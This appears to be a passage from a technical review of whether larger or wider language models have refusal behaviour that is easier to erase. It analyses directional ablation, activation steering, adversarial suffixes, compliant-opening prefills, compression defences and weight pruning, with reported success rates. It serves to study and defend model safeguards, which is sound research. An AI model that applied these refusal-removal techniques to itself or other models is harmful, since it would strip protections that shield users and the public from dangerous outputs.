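This comparison can't isolate the effect of width. The models come from several families, and the wider ones also have more parameters, so better training or greater general ability could produce the same pattern. The plots can also hide a linear boundary. In Gemma-1.1 7B, harmful and harmless requests looked mixed along the top two directions, but adding a third revealed a flat boundary between them.

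Wu and Wei's probes already detected harm well in Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has a width of 896, so harm can be read from far fewer than 2,000 entries. The probes improved steadily with model size, with no sudden jump at a particular width. The premise is therefore probably right about the trend for harm in base models, but the emotion experiment adds little support for it.

### What the square-root bound measures

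Teo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect width to matter. Take $N$ activations $x_i$ of width $D$ and label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then find the weights $w$, of length at most $L$, that match those labels best. The average quality of the match is the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers. If the activations follow a normal distribution, then up to a constant factor,

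$$\mathfrak{R}_N = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|w\| \le L} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, w^\top x_i\right] \lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the coin toss for activation $i$. Going from 896 entries to 3,584 doubles the bound, and using four times as many examples halves it.

The team infers that compressing activations should weaken linear classifiers and make an effective steering vector harder to find. But the labels in this formula are random, so the bound limits how well a linear classifier can fit noise. It does not show whether a real concept, such as harm, lies along one direction. In learning theory, higher complexity is usually worse for a classifier because it allows a larger gap between performance on training examples and on new ones.

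Even the dependence on width comes from an assumption. The normal distribution in the proof gives every entry the same variance, so wider activations are also longer vectors. If every activation has length $R$, the more general theorem behind the result gives $LR/\sqrt{N}$, whatever the width.

Extra width can also make a direction harder to find. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are a distance $g$ apart, and activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis. A difference in means from $n$ prompts of each kind then contains random noise with a typical length of $\sqrt{2D/n}$, so its cosine with the true direction is about

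$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2 + 2D/n}}.$$

With 128 prompts of each kind and a gap of 6, the cosine is about 0.85 at a width of 896 and 0.63 at 3,584. The gap would have to double to 12 for the wider model to match the narrower one. Real activations scatter unevenly, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that width helps only if the gap grows fast enough to outweigh the noise.

### Compressing activations to protect refusal

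Teo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the argument. In experiments using two methods, they compressed part of a chat model, fine-tuned it, and tested whether refusal survived steering and ablation.

One method compresses a single attention head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much the head draws on each earlier token. In Llama-2 7B, it reduces them from 128 numbers to 64 in every layer. The other method, Bottleneck, halves the width of the whole activation after the first layer and then expands it again.

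The table shows the share of harmful JailbreakBench requests that each model refused after directional ablation. The "fine-tuned only" models had the same refusal training as those with a compressed head, but no compression.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned only | One head compressed | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
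| Qwen2 7B | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Refusal became much harder to erase, although fine-tuning alone accounts for roughly half of the improvement in most cases. The rest may not support the argument, because neither method makes the model narrow. Compressing one head leaves the residual stream at its full width, and in Qwen2 the team compressed the head in only the last eight layers. The Bottleneck method narrows the activation at one point, but the layers after it can write to every entry again.

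The effect also depends heavily on where the compression is applied. When the team tried the same compression in eight different heads of Llama-2, the refusal rate under steering ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Fine-tuning without compression averaged 0.66, so compressing some heads was no better than compressing none. Moving the bottleneck from the first layer to the last reduced the refusal rate from 0.95 to 0.45, below the 0.55 from matching fine-tuning without it. If having fewer dimensions protected refusal, the location should matter much less.

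Perhaps the compression disrupts an early computation, and fine-tuning then rebuilds refusal in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. That would explain why compressing after the first layer works best. It would also be useful for training refusal, but it wouldn't show that ordinary wide models are easier to attack than ordinary narrow ones.

Some of the protection also made the models less useful. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, compressing one head lowered accuracy from 24% to 2% in Llama-2, from 51% to 15% in Gemma and from 82% to 28% in Qwen2. Without any attack, the compressed Llama-2 also refused 28% of harmless requests, while the original refused none. Bottleneck lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 3 points in Llama-2 and 5 in Gemma, but by 54 in Qwen2, where it also protected refusal least.

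Compression also didn't protect against adversarial suffixes, an attack that doesn't use a direction. The suffixes succeeded in 42% of cases against the original Llama-2, 43% against the Bottleneck version and 53% against the version with a compressed head. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may not carry over to attacks of this kind.

### From reading harm to erasing refusal

Attackers want to erase refusal, but the concept that becomes more linear as models grow is harm, or emotion in Teo and colleagues' probes. Even if a more linear concept is easier to erase, this doesn't show that refusal becomes easier to erase.

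Suppose a model represents harm on one axis and refusal on another, and refuses whenever the refusal coordinate exceeds 2. Writing each point as (harm, refusal), harmless requests average (0, 0) in both a small model and a large one, while harmful requests average (2, 4) in the small model and (6, 4) in the large one. In both models, each kind of request has a standard deviation of 1 along each axis.

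| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (2, 4) | (6, 4) |
| AUROC of a probe on the harm axis | 0.921 | 0.99999 |
| After erasing the refusal axis | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| After erasing the harm axis | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Harm is far easier to read in the large model, but erasing the refusal axis reduces the refusal coordinate to 0 and makes both models answer. Both still refuse when the harm axis is erased. This is consistent with the abliterated models, in which harm stayed readable after refusal was gone.

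In a real model, later layers may use the harm coordinate to produce refusal, so erasing that coordinate early enough could stop refusal too. Greater separation along it still wouldn't make refusal easier to erase, because ablation removes the whole coordinate.

A wider gap in harm can make refusal harder to erase, because researchers usually erase a difference in means rather than a pure refusal axis. In this example, the difference in means points more towards harm in the large model, where it is (6, 4), than in the small one, where it is (2, 4). Take a request that both models refuse more firmly than average, at (2, 8) in the small model and (6, 8) in the large one. Erasing the difference in means moves the request to (−1.6, 0.8) in the small model, which now answers, and to (−1.8, 2.8) in the large one, which still refuses.

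Arditi and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing among candidate directions according to their effect on refusal. The argument would also be stronger for a model whose harm and refusal directions are nearly the same, as they seem to be in GPT-OSS 20B's prompt activations, because finding the harm direction would then mean finding the refusal direction too. Even so, this would not show that a wider gap between the two directions leaves less refusal after erasure.

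Teo and colleagues' own results also count against the premise. They describe Qwen2 0.5B as separating harmful from harmless requests less linearly than larger models such as Llama-2 7B. Yet steering lowered its refusal rate to 0.01, compared with 0.11 for Qwen2 7B. Llama Guard 2 rated 27% of the smaller model's replies as safe, compared with 18% of the larger Qwen2 model's, so the smaller model did not always give a harmful answer when it stopped refusing.

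The compressed models don't fit the premise well either. Probes for harm became less accurate on the compressed versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, as expected from the argument. In Qwen2, probe accuracy fell only slightly, but compressing one head still raised refusal after ablation from 0.00 to 0.98.

Tests of other behaviours give no more support to the idea that separability makes steering easier. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours, including personality traits and imitations of public figures, and found that measures of how well a steering vector separates its examples did not predict whether steering would succeed. The study compared behaviours, not model sizes, but if separation made steering easier in general, these measures should have predicted success.

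### Three meanings of "easier to erase"

"Easier to erase" could mean that less refusal remains in a larger model afterwards, that the model's other abilities suffer less, or that researchers have to erase fewer directions. Erasure can be easier by one of these measures and harder by another. For example, a large model might keep refusing until researchers erase five directions and then lose none of its general knowledge, while a small one might stop refusing after losing one direction but also stop writing coherently. Teo and colleagues' conclusion is mainly about how much refusal remains.

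On that measure, the thirteen older chat models showed no general decline with size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite of what the argument predicts when they steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models. Their test gave each model a harmful request with two possible answers, one that refuses and one that complies, and measured how much steering changed the probability of the refusing answer. They summarised the peak effect $y$ for a model with $x$ billion parameters as

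$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

This gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. A curve with three constants can fit almost any three falling points, so the formula has little predictive value. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7B and 13B, and ablation without a system prompt produced a similar pattern in the same three models. So Llama-2 13B may really be harder to push away from refusal than the 7B model, for reasons that don't make the 70B model much harder still.

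Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the added vector. A simpler possibility is that the vector was too short relative to the activations. Raj (2026) notes in *How Far Can You Steer?* that steering coefficients aren't comparable across layers or models, because the typical length of activations varies. Raj therefore reports the added vector's length divided by the typical activation length. Ali and colleagues don't report this ratio. Ablation avoids the problem because it removes the whole component, however long it is.

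Larger models may also recover from steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that in 3.8% of cases Llama-3.3 70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Smaller Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models did so less often. The effect is small and the experiment wasn't about refusal, but this kind of recovery is another way size might make steering less effective.

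Damage to other abilities has to be measured differently, because stronger steering usually increases both the change in the target behaviour and the damage. For each behaviour, Raj selects the strongest effect that keeps the estimated loss on three general tests within a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then repeats the tests on new questions. In the repeat tests, only 37.5% of the settings selected under the 1-point limit still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit.

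Small differences in damage between two model sizes can therefore disappear on new questions. The settings that passed could also harm abilities outside the three tests. Raj studied only four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show the effect of size, but the same procedure could be used to test it. The best existing evidence that larger models suffer less damage is that the TruthfulQA loss shrank with size in the thirteen-model study, though the Qwen2.5 models showed the reverse.

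Larger Qwen2.5 models have more directions that can each remove refusal when erased alone, while larger Qwen3 models seem to require erasing more directions together, at least up to 8B. Neither result shows that larger models require erasing fewer directions.

### Pruning harmful replies from four sizes of Qwen2.5

A study of individual weights provides the clearest trend with size, though for a different behaviour. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters a chat model uses to write a harmful reply once its refusal has been bypassed. They wanted to know whether setting those parameters to zero would stop harmful replies without damaging general ability.

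Their method starts with harmful replies and computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is high when the model gives such a reply a low probability. Each weight $W$ then gets the score

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}.$$

A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful reply less likely. The team takes the weights with the most negative scores, leaves out those that matter most for ordinary instructions, and sets the rest to zero. In its main experiments, the team set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero, or 70,000 to 140,000 weights in a 14B model.

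To compare sizes, the researchers used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B. They started each reply with a compliant opening to get past refusal. They then pruned different numbers of weights and compared the harmfulness of the replies with accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. At 1.5B, pruning could not separate harmful replies from general ability, because reducing one also reduced the other. At 7B, it could separate them, but accuracy fell considerably. Separation worked best at 14B and 32B.

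The trend doesn't clearly continue from 14B to 32B. Pruning that lowered TriviaQA scores by at most 5 points reduced harmfulness by 96.3% at 14B and 94.0% at 32B. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the reductions were 95.2% and 90.8%. They advise caution about differences between models because they searched for settings that showed separation, not for the best result in each model.

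Stronger refusal could explain part of the trend from 1.5B to 14B. Pruning often makes a model refuse more, even after a compliant opening, and in the 14B model the refusal rate rose from 87% to 99%. These added refusals can inflate the measured drop in harmfulness. In an early chat version of OLMo-3 7B, pruning reduced harmfulness by 82% when the model could still refuse, but by only 39% when refusal was disabled. The two larger Qwen models also pass the test with refusal disabled, but the size comparison with the 1.5B and 7B models uses only the compliant opening. The two smaller models might differ from the larger ones in how readily pruning strengthens refusal, as well as in how they organise harmful replies.

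"Separable" also has a different meaning in this study. The pruning experiment separates the ability to write harmful replies from other abilities, whereas a linear probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Pruning also doesn't involve a direction. It sets a small number of individual weights to zero, and the rest of the model can still use every direction in the activations. Directional ablation removes one component of every activation, and many weights may contribute to that component.

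Erasing refusal makes a model comply with more harmful requests, whereas pruning these weights makes it comply with fewer. If the trend holds, larger models are easier to protect by pruning with few side effects, but that doesn't mean their refusals are easier to remove.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether recognising harm and refusing it depend on the same weights. In the models they compared, they identified separate sets of weights for writing harmful replies, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it. Any two of these sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. Removing the weights for harmful replies left detection and explanation largely intact, but removing the weights for refusal made detection worse. Llama-3.1 8B labelled more harmless requests harmful, and Qwen2.5 14B missed more harmful ones. Recognising harm and refusing it are therefore not fully independent in these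 models, even though their most important weights are mostly different. The team did not repeat the refusal experiment across the four Qwen sizes, which would have shown whether refusal also becomes easier to remove without other damage as models grow.
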